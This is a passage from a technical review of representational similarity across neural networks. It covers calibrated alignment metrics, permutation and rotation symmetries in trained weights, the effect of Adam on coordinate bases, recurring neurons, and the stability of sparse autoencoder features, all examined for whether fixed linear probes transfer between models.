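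The original 1,024 items remained the queries, while the collections searched for neighbours grew to 1 million items from Wikipedia and 15 million from LAION, a dataset of captioned web images. For the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA-3B, mKNN fell from 0.135 to 0.008 at k = 10 and from 0.058 to 0.001 at k = 1. The score expected by chance falls even faster, so the remaining overlap is well above chance, but identical representations would score 1 at any collection size. The score was stable when k was kept at 1% of the collection.

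With a million items, stronger language models also no longer aligned better with DINOv2 when alignment was measured over each item's 10 nearest neighbours, but they did when it was measured over the nearest 1% of the collection. Choosing new layers at each size or using detailed captions of about 500 words did not prevent the drop in alignment. The neighbourhood agreement that survives null calibration therefore seems to be agreement on broad categories.

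Pairs of models of the same modality held up much better. At k = 1, two OpenLLaMA models of different sizes kept an overlap of 0.59 to 0.62 up to a million items, and two DINOv2 models stayed between 0.35 and 0.45. The models in each pair come from the same family, which presumably helps. DINOv2 and CLIP, which have different training recipes, overlapped less, but their overlap was still far more stable than that of any image–text pair. Same-modality comparisons are the relevant ones for moving a probe from one language model to another.

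Koepke and colleagues also dropped the assumption that each image has exactly one caption. They used a dataset with up to 12 generated images per caption and 11 generated captions per image. mKNN at k = 10 fell from 0.119 to 0.012 as they added images, and from 0.110 to 0.008 as they added captions. This drop is weak evidence about the models, because an image's nearest neighbours are now other images generated from the same caption, whereas the caption's nearest neighbours are necessarily other captions. CKA on the same data hardly changed, staying between 0.63 and 0.66 as images were added and between 0.47 and 0.50 as captions were added. Koepke and colleagues therefore treat the drop as a limitation of mKNN.

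Finally, they tested whether the 2024 trend had continued. They evaluated 55 language models and singled out those that beat Llama-3-70B, the strongest model in the original study, on at least one benchmark. They fitted a line to the original models and used it to predict how well the newer ones would align with DINOv2. Alignment had levelled off, and on four tests of science, mathematics, general knowledge and logic, the line's predictions were less accurate than guessing the newer models' average every time (R² between −1.75 and −0.58).

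On two tests closer to plain text prediction, the trend partly continued, with R² of 0.30 and 0.49. Each comparison also used a fixed vision model, which may limit how far any language model can align with it. The levelling-off appeared with all four sizes of DINOv2, but nobody has yet tested what happens when the language and vision models improve together.

### Untrained networks

Calibration against shuffled data rules out chance, but it doesn't show that the similarity was learned. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) studied 16 language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on 800 reasoning problems. For the 14 models of up to 14 billion parameters, it also measured CKA between versions with random weights. CKA averaged 0.864 between the untrained networks and 0.612 between the trained ones. Usama and Chang conclude that the shared transformer design makes models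 similar and that training makes them less so.

These scores were not calibrated. With 800 inputs, unrelated isotropic activations of width 4,096 would already score about 0.84, so a CKA of 0.864 is not strong evidence of similarity by itself. But width alone cannot explain the gap between trained and untrained networks, because training does not change a model's width and both groups processed the same 800 problems. Width could contribute only if untrained networks spread their variance more evenly than trained ones, which would raise their effective dimension and therefore their chance score.

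Neighbour overlap is a better measure because width barely affects it. With k = 5, the overlap expected by chance is about 0.006, while the untrained networks scored 0.592 and the trained ones 0.435. Untrained networks therefore share far more neighbours than chance would produce, and more than trained networks do.

A plausible reason is that random weights still preserve some of the similarity between inputs. The 800 problems come from four benchmarks, and two prompts with the same format and many of the same words tend to produce similar activations in almost any network. Null calibration would not remove this agreement, because the agreement depends on the correct pairing of inputs. High calibrated scores between two language models may therefore partly reflect their shared input text. This is less of a problem when comparing images with captions, since raw pixels and raw text have little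 in common.

The result also depends on the layer. The trained models had an average CKA of 0.875 in their earlier layers, about the same as the untrained networks, but only 0.274 in their later layers. Because the comparison is between trained and untrained models, it doesn't show whether large trained models are more alike than small ones.

Usama and Chang also trained linear probes to predict from one model's activations whether its answer would be correct, and tested them on the other models. The probes were right 66% of the time on average, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome.

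### What shared neighbours are worth to a linear readout

Agreement on neighbours does little to constrain a linear probe's scores. For example, 33 prompts might form three tight groups of 11, one harmless, one borderline and one harmful. In network A, these groups lie at positions 1, 2 and 3 along the probe's direction, so the harmful prompts score highest and the AUROC is 1. In network B, each group has the same internal arrangement, but the harmless group lies at 1, the harmful group at 2 and the borderline group at 3, so the borderline prompts score higher than the harmful ones.

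Every prompt has the same ten nearest neighbours in both networks, so mKNN is 1. The spanning trees share 30 of their 32 links. But the probe's AUROC in B is 0.5, because the harmful prompts score higher than all the harmless ones and none of the borderline ones. If the groups differ only along this direction, fitting a new linear probe on B doesn't help either, since the harmful group lies between the other two. A vote among labelled neighbours would still classify every prompt correctly.

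Two networks that disagree about distances may still be able to share a readout, since a fitted linear map can undo an uneven stretch. CKA is therefore too strict a test for a probe that comes with a fitted map, while mKNN is too lenient. SVCCA is a closer match because it compares the main directions of variation in two networks and is unaffected by invertible linear maps between them. Gröger and colleagues computed it for 48 of their image–text pairs, and its upward trend with scale also disappeared after calibration.

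Two language models are likely to agree more closely than an image model and a text model. Koepke and colleagues gave language models from different families the same captions of photographs and ranked the distances between photographs of the same class. The rankings correlated at 0.94 to 0.98. When they ranked the distances between all the photographs, vision–language pairs reached only 51% to 58% of the agreement that vision models reach with one another. The correlations between language models suggest that they can share much of their metric geometry, at least for inputs of this kind. This is promising for probes on anchor coordinates, though a rotation could still break a frozen probe.

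## Why two networks can share a geometry and still differ in coordinates

A frozen probe fitted to one network can fail on another with the same geometry because ordinary training does not determine which unit or direction represents a given concept. This follows from a symmetry in how networks are initialized and trained.

### Reordering the units

Take two units in a hidden layer and swap them, together with their biases and all their incoming and outgoing weights. The argument needs three premises:

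1. The swapped network is as likely a starting point as the original. Standard initialisation draws the weights of a layer independently from one distribution, whatever the unit's number.
2. Both networks compute the same function. The next layer adds up the contributions of all units, and a sum does not depend on the order of its terms.
3. Training treats the units alike. If two copies start out swapped relative to each other and see the same data in the same order, they also end up swapped.

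Suppose some starting weights lead to a network whose unit 17 responds to trees. Then other starting weights, exactly as probable, lead to the same network with units 17 and 2,000 swapped, so that unit 2,000 responds to trees. The same holds for any series of swaps, so every ordering of the trained units is equally likely. For a layer of 4,096 units, the number of orderings has about 13,000 digits.

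The proofs have become more general over time. *Exchangeability and Kernel Invariance in Trained MLPs* (2018) covers the inner layers of simple feedforward networks, and *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (2023) shows that all reorderings are equally likely. *Exchangeability in Neural Network and its Application to Dynamic Pruning* (2025) extends the result to any group of parameters that can trade places without changing the network's function. *Permutation-Equivariant Flow Matching for Alignment-Free Neural Weight Generation* (2026) lists conditions under which premise 3 holds for stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and for Adam, the usual optimiser for language models. Ordinary training meets these conditions, which are that the loss and the stopping rule do not depend on the order of the units, interchangeable weights share their settings, and the optimiser's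 running statistics start at zero.

A preset readout w therefore has the same expected performance as any reordering of w. A designer who chooses unit 17 as the tree detector before training does as well, on average, as one who picks a unit at random. A trial run doesn't help unless the final run repeats its initial weights, because the tree detector's position in one run carries no information about its position in an independent run.

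The argument doesn't rule out readouts that treat all units alike, such as the average activation of a layer or the length of h, because reordering the units doesn't change them. But a designer could use these readouts only for properties that show up in a layer's total activity, and there is little reason to expect trees to be one of them.

### Rotating the residual stream

In a transformer, the design behind most language models, the layers communicate through a shared vector called the residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream through one matrix and adds its result back through another. Jackson (2023) points out in *An Isometric Stochastic Optimizer* that the stream's coordinates can therefore be rotated, not just reordered, without changing the network's output. For a rotation Q, replacing every reading matrix W with WQᵀ and every writing matrix V with QV turns the stream h into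 Qh. The layers then receive WQᵀQh = Wh, as before.

Gradient descent preserves this symmetry during training, because the gradient rotates along with the weights. Two networks that start as rotated copies and train on the same data give identical outputs at every step. Rotation also leaves the distribution of Gaussian initial weights unchanged, so every rotation of the trained stream is equally likely. A direction chosen in advance is therefore no better than a random one.

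Adam breaks the rotation symmetry. It divides the step for each weight by a running estimate of how large that weight's gradient usually is, so its first step moves every weight by about the same amount. For a gradient of (5, 1), the first step is proportional to (1, 1). After a rotation by 45 degrees, the same gradient becomes (2.8, 4.2) and the step is again (1, 1), but in the original coordinates that step is (1.4, 0), so the two runs differ from the first step. Swapping the coordinates or flipping their signs doesn't cause this difference, because it only reorders the gradient sizes or leaves them unchanged.

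*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) shows that gradient descent and the newer optimisers Muon and Shampoo preserve a rotation between two otherwise identical networks during training, while Adam, RMSProp, Lion and Adafactor do not. In one experiment, Singh trained transformers that were identical except for a rotation inside each attention head. With Adam, they diverged at the first step, and by the end of training the matrices that determine where the heads attend differed by 56%.

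Adam's bias toward the native axes also appears to produce outlier coordinates. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, studied a 200-million-parameter model in which 20 to 60 of the 1,280 residual stream coordinates in a typical layer sometimes took extreme values. If concepts lay along random directions, each would spread over all coordinates and such outliers should not occur. The researchers ruled out normalisation as the cause, found rounding error unlikely, and suspected Adam.

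Caples and Neuhaus then tested the suspicion directly in *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*. They trained the same 12-million-parameter model once with Adam and once with SGD, and measured excess kurtosis, which is zero for Gaussian values and grows with the number and size of outliers. Excess kurtosis exceeded 100 with Adam and stayed near zero with SGD, although SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss.

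*Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues, 2024) found that Adam also benefits from the native axes. Running Adam in randomly rotated coordinates slowed training by 16% for GPT-2 and 96% for an image transformer.

This doesn't help a preset readout much. Adam distinguishes the coordinate axes from other directions, but it treats all the axes alike, so a feature that lies along axis 17 in one network could lie along axis 2,000 in another.

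### How well the premises hold

Normalisation is the first complication. The network rescales the stream before most layers, often with RMSNorm, which divides the vector by the root mean square of its coordinates. Rotation doesn't change that number, and *ARO* (2026) uses this to show that the rotation symmetry is exact. But many models also multiply each coordinate by its own learned gain. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026) proves that once the gains differ, the only remaining symmetries are reorderings and sign flips, unless one absorbs the gains into the neighbouring weights. With LayerNorm, which also subtracts the mean, a sign flip must apply to all coordinates at once. So learned gains weaken the rotation argument even for gradient descent. They don't affect the reordering argument, because they normally all start at 1 and each gain moves with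 its coordinate.

Biases don't break the rotation argument, for the same reason. The argument applies to the residual stream but not to the hidden units within a layer, because those units go through elementwise nonlinearities, such as setting negative activations to zero. Hidden units can be reordered without changing what the network computes, but they can't in general be rotated.

Structure tied to particular units before training is an exception. Some transformers add a fixed code for word order to the residual stream. The code has a different pattern in each coordinate, so the coordinates are not interchangeable even before training. In a convolutional image network, the channels are interchangeable but the image locations are not, so a designer can know before training which units will respond to the top left corner. The input pixels and output labels have fixed places in any network.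 A preset readout can use such units, much as the genome can use the retina in Turner's argument.

In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) fitted the best rotation R between the residual stream activations of one Pythia-70m language model (width 512) and those of each of eight others that differed only in their seed. If two models had the same coordinates, R would be the identity matrix. The distance of R from the identity averaged 31.99, compared with 32.00 for a random rotation. The angles of R also matched those of random rotations.

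Both results are also consistent with a random reordering of the coordinates, which would lie about 32 from the identity and have similarly spread angles. A third measurement, the distance from R to the closest reordering, was 29.6. That is about what one expects for a random rotation, whereas a pure reordering would give 0. The streams therefore seem to differ by more than the order of their coordinates. However, where activations barely vary, the data only weakly constrain the fit, so part of R may be noise, which also looks random.

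McCann also trained five tiny transformers of width 64 that all received the same fixed six-dimensional position code. The distance from R to the identity was 10.80 to 11.25, slightly less than the 11.31 of a random rotation. If six dimensions had stayed fixed and the other 58 had rotated at random, the distance would be about 10.77. A fixed code may keep a few directions the same across networks while the rest vary.

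### What width does to a preset direction

Suppose a network represents a concept along a unit vector u, drawn uniformly at random in d dimensions, and a preset probe reads along a unit vector w. The squares of u's coordinates add up to 1 and are equal on average, so each averages 1/d. If we choose axes so that w lies along one of them, the cosine between u and w is one of u's coordinates. The squared cosine therefore also averages 1/d, and the cosine is typically about 1/√d in size.

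To turn this into an AUROC, let the inputs with and without the concept form two clouds with the same noise in every direction, whose centres lie 4 standard deviations apart along u. A probe at cosine c to u sees a separation of only 4c. The difference between a random positive and a random negative score then has mean 4c and standard deviation √2, which gives

AUROC = Φ(4c / √2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

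| Probe | Cosine with u | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Correct direction, any width | 1 | 0.998 |
| Preset, d = 256 | 0.063 | 0.57 |
| Preset, d = 4,096 | 0.016 | 0.52 |
| Preset, d = 12,288 (the width of GPT-3) | 0.009 | 0.51 |

These figures assume a positive cosine. Half the time the cosine is negative, and the AUROC is then as far below 0.5 as it would be above 0.5 with a positive cosine of the same size. At d = 256, for example, it falls to 0.43. The average AUROC over seeds is therefore exactly 0.5 at every width.

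Larger models might separate concepts more cleanly, but an AUROC of 0.9 at a typical positive cosine would require the clouds to be 29 standard deviations apart at width 256 and 116 at width 4,096. Even then, the cosine would be as likely to be negative as positive. Uneven noise changes these numbers but not the conclusion. If the noise along u has ten times the average variance, a separation of 4 standard deviations along u is a longer distance, and the AUROC at width 4,096 rises only from 0.52 to 0.56.

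The mean squared cosine is also 1/d when Adam has aligned a concept with a single axis. A probe that reads one preset unit then has a cosine of plus or minus 1 with probability 1/d and of 0 otherwise. At width 4,096, it would find the concept in one network out of 4,096 on average and read nothing relevant in the others. In both cases, a fixed probe does worse in bigger models because d is larger.

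### The wide-network limit

Width does help independently trained networks share a geometry. Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023), in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, tested a theory of what happens as layers become infinitely wide. They used μP, which scales initial weights and learning rates so that the network's features keep changing during training at any width. According to the theory, the units of an infinitely wide layer act like independent draws from one distribution, which is the same for every seed.

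A kernel entry, divided by the width, is an average over these draws:

K(x, x′) = (1/N) · Σ hᵢ(x) hᵢ(x′)

With enough units, the average settles on the same value in every run, just as two large opinion polls report nearly the same percentages. The individual units remain random, so unit 17 in one network is as unrelated to unit 17 in another as the seventeenth respondents in the two polls are to each other. In the limit of infinitely many units, two networks trained from different seeds would therefore have a CKA of 1, but a probe that reads chosen units in one network would still fail on the other.

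Vyas and colleagues found that networks of practical size can come close to this limit. On an easy image task with 5 million training images, networks of width 128 behaved almost like much wider ones for a full pass through the data. Widths near 512 were needed on the harder ImageNet dataset, and about 4,000 for a transformer making one pass through Wikipedia text. Kernels, attention patterns and the outputs for individual test inputs all approached those of the widest network. The outputs are the most reliable evidence, since CKA can rise with width by chance.

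Narrow networks at first tracked wide ones, but the agreement weakened as training went on and the narrow networks fell behind. This happened sooner on harder tasks. Part of the gap was random variation between seeds. This variation shrinks as width grows, and averaging the outputs of several networks removes it. But averages of narrow networks still did worse than a single wide one, so narrow networks also differ systematically from wide ones. Repeated passes over the same data could enlarge the differences.

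All of this holds for a fixed amount of training. Vyas and colleagues make no claim about increasing width and training time together, which is how developers usually scale language models. The limit is a good reason to expect a shared metric geometry from width alone, but a weaker reason to expect one in the largest models, because their longer training gives deviations more time to build up.

### Equal and nearly equal outputs

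Another body of theory asks what two networks must share if they make the same predictions. It covers models that compute the probability of an output y, such as the next token (a word or word fragment), from

p(y|x) ∝ exp(f(x)·g(y))

Here f(x), the network's last representation of the input x, has m coordinates, and g(y) is a learned vector for each possible output y. Most language models and many classifiers have this form.

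The theorem requires diversity: the vectors f(x), and the differences between the vectors g(y), must each reach into all m dimensions. If two such models give every output the same probability on every input, then f(x) = A f′(x) for some invertible matrix A. The proof is short. Comparing any output y with a reference output y₀ gives

log p(y|x) − log p(y₀|x) = f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀))

The left side is the same for both models. We can choose m outputs whose differences g(y) − g(y₀) are linearly independent and make these differences the columns of a matrix L, with L′ the corresponding matrix for the second model. Then Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x), and multiplying by the inverse of Lᵀ gives f(x) = Af′(x), where A = (Lᵀ)⁻¹L′ᵀ.

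Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, note that GPT-2 can easily satisfy the condition because its roughly 50,000 tokens far outnumber its dimensions. A classifier that only tells cats from dogs cannot satisfy it if its representation has more than one dimension (m > 1). Its two outputs determine only one direction, so the others could encode, for example, the background colour.

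Under the theorem, any linear probe on one model's last representation has an exact counterpart on the other's, although A need not preserve distances.

Separately trained models never have exactly equal outputs. The usual measure of how close their outputs are is KL divergence, the average penalty, in log probability, for using one model's predictions in place of the other's. Nielsen and colleagues prove that the KL divergence between two models can be arbitrarily small even when no linear map comes close to relating their representations.

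In one construction, the first model places clusters of inputs around a circle, one cluster per label, and the second model places the same clusters in a different order. Both models assign each input to the right label, and their predictions differ only in which wrong labels rank next. As the models grow more confident, the wrong labels receive so little probability that they hardly affect the KL divergence between the models, but the clusters stay where they are. In a simulation, KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the mean canonical correlation between the models' representations, which would be 1 if they were linearly related, never exceeded 0.001.

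A similar shuffling of clusters occurred in real training. Two image classifiers had almost the same test loss, 1.19 and 1.18, but one placed trucks between cars and ships and the other between cars and horses. The mean canonical correlation between their representations was 0.55. Their KL divergence was about 1.1, which is not tiny, and the representations had only two dimensions, where crowding is severe. In a further test on artificial data, wider networks had more similar outputs and representations.

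A stricter measure does give a guarantee. Logits are the raw scores f(x)·g(y) before the network turns them into probabilities, and the logit distance D is the root-mean-square difference between two models' logit vectors. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, prove that

mean canonical correlation ≥ 1 − D² / (mμ)

where μ is the variance of the logits in the weakest of the m directions they span. If D² is 1% of mμ, the correlation is at least 0.99. Unlike KL divergence, D counts a disagreement about an unlikely output in full.

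KL divergence limits D if every output has probability at least τ, but the limit is too loose to be useful. D² can be up to 4(ln τ)²/τ times the KL divergence. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, τ is at most 1/50,000, so the factor is at least 23 million.

The difference affects what linear probes can recover. The 2026 study trained student networks to imitate a teacher that recognised bird species and encoded 33 visual attributes, such as crest colour. Students trained on KL divergence matched the teacher's accuracy on species, but newly fitted linear probes recovered the attributes barely more often than the 3% expected from guessing. With the better of two logit-based objectives, probe accuracy came within 17 percentage points of the teacher's. Ordinary language-model training minimises KL divergence from the data, up to a constant, so it offers only the weaker guarantee.

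The theorems also require both networks to have the same output set and, for the exact result, the same m. They cover only the last representation, and a comparable theorem for earlier layers is still an open problem.

### What can break the symmetry

A frozen probe can work on both networks only if something gives their coordinates the same meaning. The most direct way to do this is to start both networks from the same initial weights. Their initial weights are then no longer independent draws, and whatever made unit 17 likely to become a tree detector in one network is also present in the other.

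Sharing some of the final weights can work too. McCann trained a tiny transformer to track nested brackets, then trained four more with its input and output weights copied in and frozen. A steering vector is a direction added to a network's activations to change its behaviour. One that shifted the count of open brackets had nearly the same effect in all five networks, because the shared output weights read that count from a fixed direction. A vector for a signal used mainly inside the network did not transfer. At a strength that left the original unharmed, it reduced accuracy in the others by 18 percentage points.

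Designers can also break the symmetry by adding a term to the loss that rewards unit 17 for signalling trees. This violates premise 3 and makes a preset readout possible, but it requires labelled examples of trees during training. Byrnes's gosling relies on much the same method, with a crude innate detector providing the labels.

Two language models with the same vocabulary still have arbitrary stream coordinates, but each token provides a matched pair of vectors, one from each model, and a researcher can use these pairs to estimate a map between the two coordinate systems. If the models' outputs were exactly equal, the formula A = (Lᵀ)⁻¹L′ᵀ would give the map for the last layer from the output weights alone, without running either model. Running both models on the same inputs provides matched pairs at any layer, even if their vocabularies differ.

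## Whether individual units and features recur across networks

Although a unit's position is unpredictable, two networks could still contain the same units in a different order, or the same features spread over different combinations of units. Either would help a probe that comes with a list of matching units or a map between directions, but not a frozen probe. Researchers who compare units or features almost always search the second network for the best match and ignore its index, so even a perfect match would not mean that a frozen probe works.

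### Neurons that recur across seeds

The hidden units of a transformer's feedforward layers, usually called neurons, are good candidates for recurring across networks because, unlike the residual stream, they can't be rotated freely. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared five GPT-2 models that differed only in their seed, using 100 million tokens of text. For each neuron in one model, they found the most strongly correlated neuron in each of the other four and averaged the four correlations. They then repeated the search after multiplying the other models' activations by a random matrix, which roughly amounts to a rotation, and took the difference:

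excess correlation = average best match among neurons − average best match among random directions

"Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models" counts a neuron as universal if its excess correlation is above 0.5, a threshold the paper says has no principled basis. In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons passed, or 1.3%. The share was 4.16% in GPT-2 small and 1.26% in Pythia-160M, a model from another family.

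A neuron with a good match in one model usually had about as good a match in the others. The best and worst of its four correlations differed by only 0.049 on average. Universal neurons are mostly inactive, occasionally fire strongly, and tend to have clear meanings. One fires when the previous token contains a comma, and others respond to a particular letter or to medical text.

Pythia-160M has exactly as many neurons as GPT-2 small (36,864), but its share of universal neurons is as low as GPT-2 medium's. Something other than size can therefore produce a gap as large as the one between the two GPT-2 models, so the lower share in GPT-2 medium doesn't establish that bigger models have fewer universal neurons.

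*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan, Chou and colleagues, 2025) followed five GPT-2 small models through training. The share of universal neurons rose from 4.74% after 100,000 steps to 5.71% after 300,000, and more than 80% of universal neurons were still universal at the next checkpoint. These shares may be slightly higher than the 2024 figure because a neuron needed a match in only one other model to count as universal. Setting the universal neurons to zero changed the models' predictions far more than setting all the other neurons to zero, although the others outnumber them about 16 to 1. This surprising result comes from one small architecture.

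### Why two vision studies disagree

Two studies of image classifiers seem to contradict each other. In *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023) paired the units of two networks one to one to maximize total agreement. Two trained networks matched less well than two untrained ones at every width except the narrowest, and Brown and colleagues took this as evidence against convergence. Khosla and Williams found that the units of separately trained networks match better than chance, even when the networks have different architectures or training datasets.

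The two studies use different baselines. Khosla and Williams compared two trained networks and gradually rotated the axes of one towards a random orientation, which lowered the match. Rotation preserves the geometry a network has learned, so this tests whether the network's own axes match better than arbitrary ones. An untrained baseline tests whether training makes units in different networks more alike. Suppose matched units correlate at 0.6 in two untrained networks, at 0.4 in two trained ones, and at 0.3 after one trained network is rotated. Training has then made the units less alike, but the trained networks' own axes still agree better than arbitrary axes would.

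Untrained units may match well because many random filters behave alike, responding mostly to whatever varies most in the images, such as overall brightness. Training would then make the units more specialised. Usama and Chang's untrained language models also resembled each other more than their trained ones did.

Brown and colleagues also tested the effect of width. In the infinite-width limit, every unit should have a matching unit in any other network trained the same way. But when they widened a ResNet20, a small image classifier, up to 32 times, the match between units stayed nearly constant. Widening two networks can make their geometry similar, as the wide-network theory predicts, long before it gives them the same units.

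Other researchers had seen signs of convergence in a different test, in which they reordered one network's units to match another's and averaged the two sets of weights. The accuracy lost by averaging shrank as the networks became wider. Brown and colleagues found that this loss also shrinks with width when the units are not reordered. Averaging with random weights also harms wide networks less than narrow ones, so the improvement seems to come largely from robustness to noise.

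Each network still depends on its own axes, even though another network can do equally well with different ones. When Brown and colleagues randomly rotated a layer's values just before the nonlinearity, froze that layer and retrained the later ones, accuracy dropped substantially. When they did this to several layers, the error was similar to that of a network whose early layers had never been trained.

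Copying the early layers of one network into another, freezing them, and training the rest from a new random start considerably increased the match between the two networks, and two copied blocks were enough. The later layers of one network also made fewer errors when given the other's activations directly. A frozen probe has to do something similar, and the errors fell here because the networks shared some of their weights.

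### The rotation test on twelve language models

Neither vision study covers the residual stream of a language model, where researchers usually place probes. de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, applied the rotation test there. They studied 12 models from six families, including GPT-2, Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3, with between 124 million and 3 billion parameters. They compared Pythia-160M with each of the others as follows:

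1. Run both models on the same 627 sentences and average each unit's activation over the tokens of a sentence. Leave out the first token, whose activations are often enormous.
2. On 60% of the sentences, match every unit of the target model to the source unit with the strongest correlation, positive or negative.
3. Keep these matches and measure their correlation on 20% of the sentences that played no part in the matching.
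4. Rotate the source model's activations at random and repeat the procedure, averaging over ten rotations.
5. Use the remaining sentences to help find the rotation that gives the best match.

A random rotation would make no difference if the axes were arbitrary. If the two models had the same units in a different order, no rotation could improve on the original axes.

The average correlation was 0.27 on the native axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. The drop was 0.021 (95% confidence interval 0.016 to 0.027), and the correlation fell for all 12 pairs. A second Pythia-160M with a different seed matched better than any other model, at 0.30, but rotation lowered its correlation by about as much as it did for the others. Most of its advantage therefore comes from a more similar geometry. The best rotation gave a much better match than the native axes in every case. De Varda and colleagues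 call the axes "partially canonical", which is fair, although by these numbers they are much closer to arbitrary than to canonical.

The matching rule has a known weakness in that it lets several target units share one source unit. Khosla and Williams showed that a wide network can then look similar to almost anything. For example, two networks with nothing in common can each match a third perfectly if the third contains the units of both. But rotation doesn't change the number of units, so this weakness can't explain the gap between native and rotated axes.

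A rough calculation shows what such matches are worth to a readout. Suppose a single unit in network A separates inputs with and without some property by 4 standard deviations, which gives an AUROC of 0.998. A researcher finds the matching unit in network B, whose correlation with the unit in A is ρ, and assumes that it carries information about the property only through what the two units share. The correlation between unit and property is 0.894 in A and 0.894ρ in B. With bell-shaped noise, this gives the following results:

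| Correlation between matched units | AUROC in B |
|---|---|
| 0.25 (after random rotation) | 0.63 |
| 0.27 (native axes) | 0.64 |
| 0.30 (same architecture, another seed) | 0.65 |
| 0.80 (a hypothetical, very well-matched neuron) | 0.93 |

The native axes have an advantage of about 0.01. Even these modest scores require searching for the matching unit, and a frozen probe does no such search.

The small gap is also compatible with McCann's finding that the best-fitting rotation between two Pythia-70m models looks random, because a test of the whole rotation could easily miss a slight preference for the native axes.

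The preference does appear in other comparisons. De Varda and colleagues matched units to linguistic properties such as grammaticality and the emotional tone of words, and the native axes beat random ones by 0.018 to 0.054 on average. Probes for these properties also concentrated their weight on fewer units than after a random rotation. However, a single rotation fitted to all 16 tasks did about as well as the best rotation for each task, and both did much better than the native axes. The single rotation's performance is encouraging for methods that fit one map and use it for many probes.

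### How the gap changes with training and size

To find when the preference appears, De Varda and colleagues repeated the test at 29 points during training on pairs of Pythia models with different seeds, at five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Before training, the gap between native and rotated axes averaged 0.003, indistinguishable from zero. It grew at every size and ended between 0.009 and 0.017. Most of the growth came after about 30,000 of the 143,000 steps and continued to the last checkpoint, so longer training might widen the gap.

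They suspect the cause is Adam, which treats the coordinate axes differently from other directions. If a coordinate of the stream gets most of its input from a few feedforward neurons, and those neurons recur across models, the coordinate could inherit their behaviour. They haven't tested this.

They report that the gap showed no trend with size. In all but the smallest model, the overall match between units peaked within roughly the first 2,000 steps, then dropped and only partly recovered. To compare overall geometry, they also correlated the two models' tables of pairwise similarities, a method called representational similarity analysis that ignores rotation. By this measure, the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters became more alike throughout training, while small models first converged and then drifted apart. In this experiment, greater size went with a more stable shared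 geometry but not with shared units. All five sizes are tiny by current standards, and nobody has published the same test on models with hundreds of billions of parameters.

### Features and the seed of the autoencoder

Individual units may be the wrong thing to match across networks, because many respond to several unrelated things. This is possibly because networks represent more concepts than they have units and spread each concept over many units. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to try to recover the separate concepts as directions, called features, in a large dictionary. The encoder's weight matrix is used to compute how strongly each feature is present in an activation vector, and the decoder's weight matrix contains the feature directions.

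The autoencoder is also a trained network, so two dictionaries can differ because the underlying networks differ or because the autoencoders started from different weights. Critics of feature universality often confuse these two causes, citing results about autoencoder seeds as evidence that networks learn different features.

The best-known of these results comes from Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained pairs of autoencoders on the same layer of the same language model, with the same data in the same order, and varied only the initial weights. They then matched the features one to one and counted a pair as shared if its cosine similarity was at least 0.7 in both the encoder and decoder weights. Random directions in spaces this large almost never have a similarity that high. The autoencoders shared 42% of their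 features in Pythia-160M, with a dictionary of about 32,000 features, and 30% in Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000. Each comparison used a single language model, so these figures don't show whether two models have the same features.

Some features without a counterpart were interpretable. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and a simple description predicted fairly accurately when it would fire. Even with nine autoencoders to compare, about 35% of the features in any one appeared in none of the other eight.

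Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of GPT-2. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other autoencoders and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. About half of the features were stable, and 8% to 10% were unstable. Stable features often responded to phrases or grammatical constructions, such as "so as to", while unstable ones often responded to strings of letters, such as "Tor" at the start of a word. Removing stable features damaged GPT-2's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones.

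The unstable features occupied fewer dimensions than the stable ones, and the main directions of one run's unstable features accounted for other runs' unstable features almost as well as for its own. A likely explanation is that some concepts lie in a shared low-dimensional region where many sets of axes work about equally well, and each run ends up with a different set. To test whether this could happen, Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial data from 80 features pointing in general directions and 20 features confined to a single plane. Autoencoders recovered the 80 features almost every time, but each feature in the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of runs.

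The experiment shows that the mechanism can work, but not that it explains every unstable feature in a real model. By the study's measure, the unstable features in GPT-2 spanned a region of roughly 450 to 500 effective dimensions out of 768, so knowing the region narrows down a feature's direction only a little.

### Larger dictionaries

Paulo and Belrose found that the shared fraction falls as the dictionary grows, and concluded that autoencoders diverge with scale. "Scale" here refers to the size of the dictionary, which the researcher chooses, and has nothing to do with the size of the language model. Gerasimov and colleagues' results are more mixed. The stable fraction fell in seven of the nine layers they tested as the dictionary grew from 16,384 to 65,536 features, but it rose in two. These are four of the nine:

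| Model and layer | 16,384 features | 32,768 features | 65,536 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 10 | 48% | 47% | 43% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 18 | 68% | 63% | 51% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 7 | 51% | 57% | 32% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 4 | 42% | 56% | 63% |

A falling fraction doesn't necessarily mean that fewer features are shared. Thirty per cent of Llama's dictionary is about 39,000 features, more than the entire dictionary for Pythia-160M.

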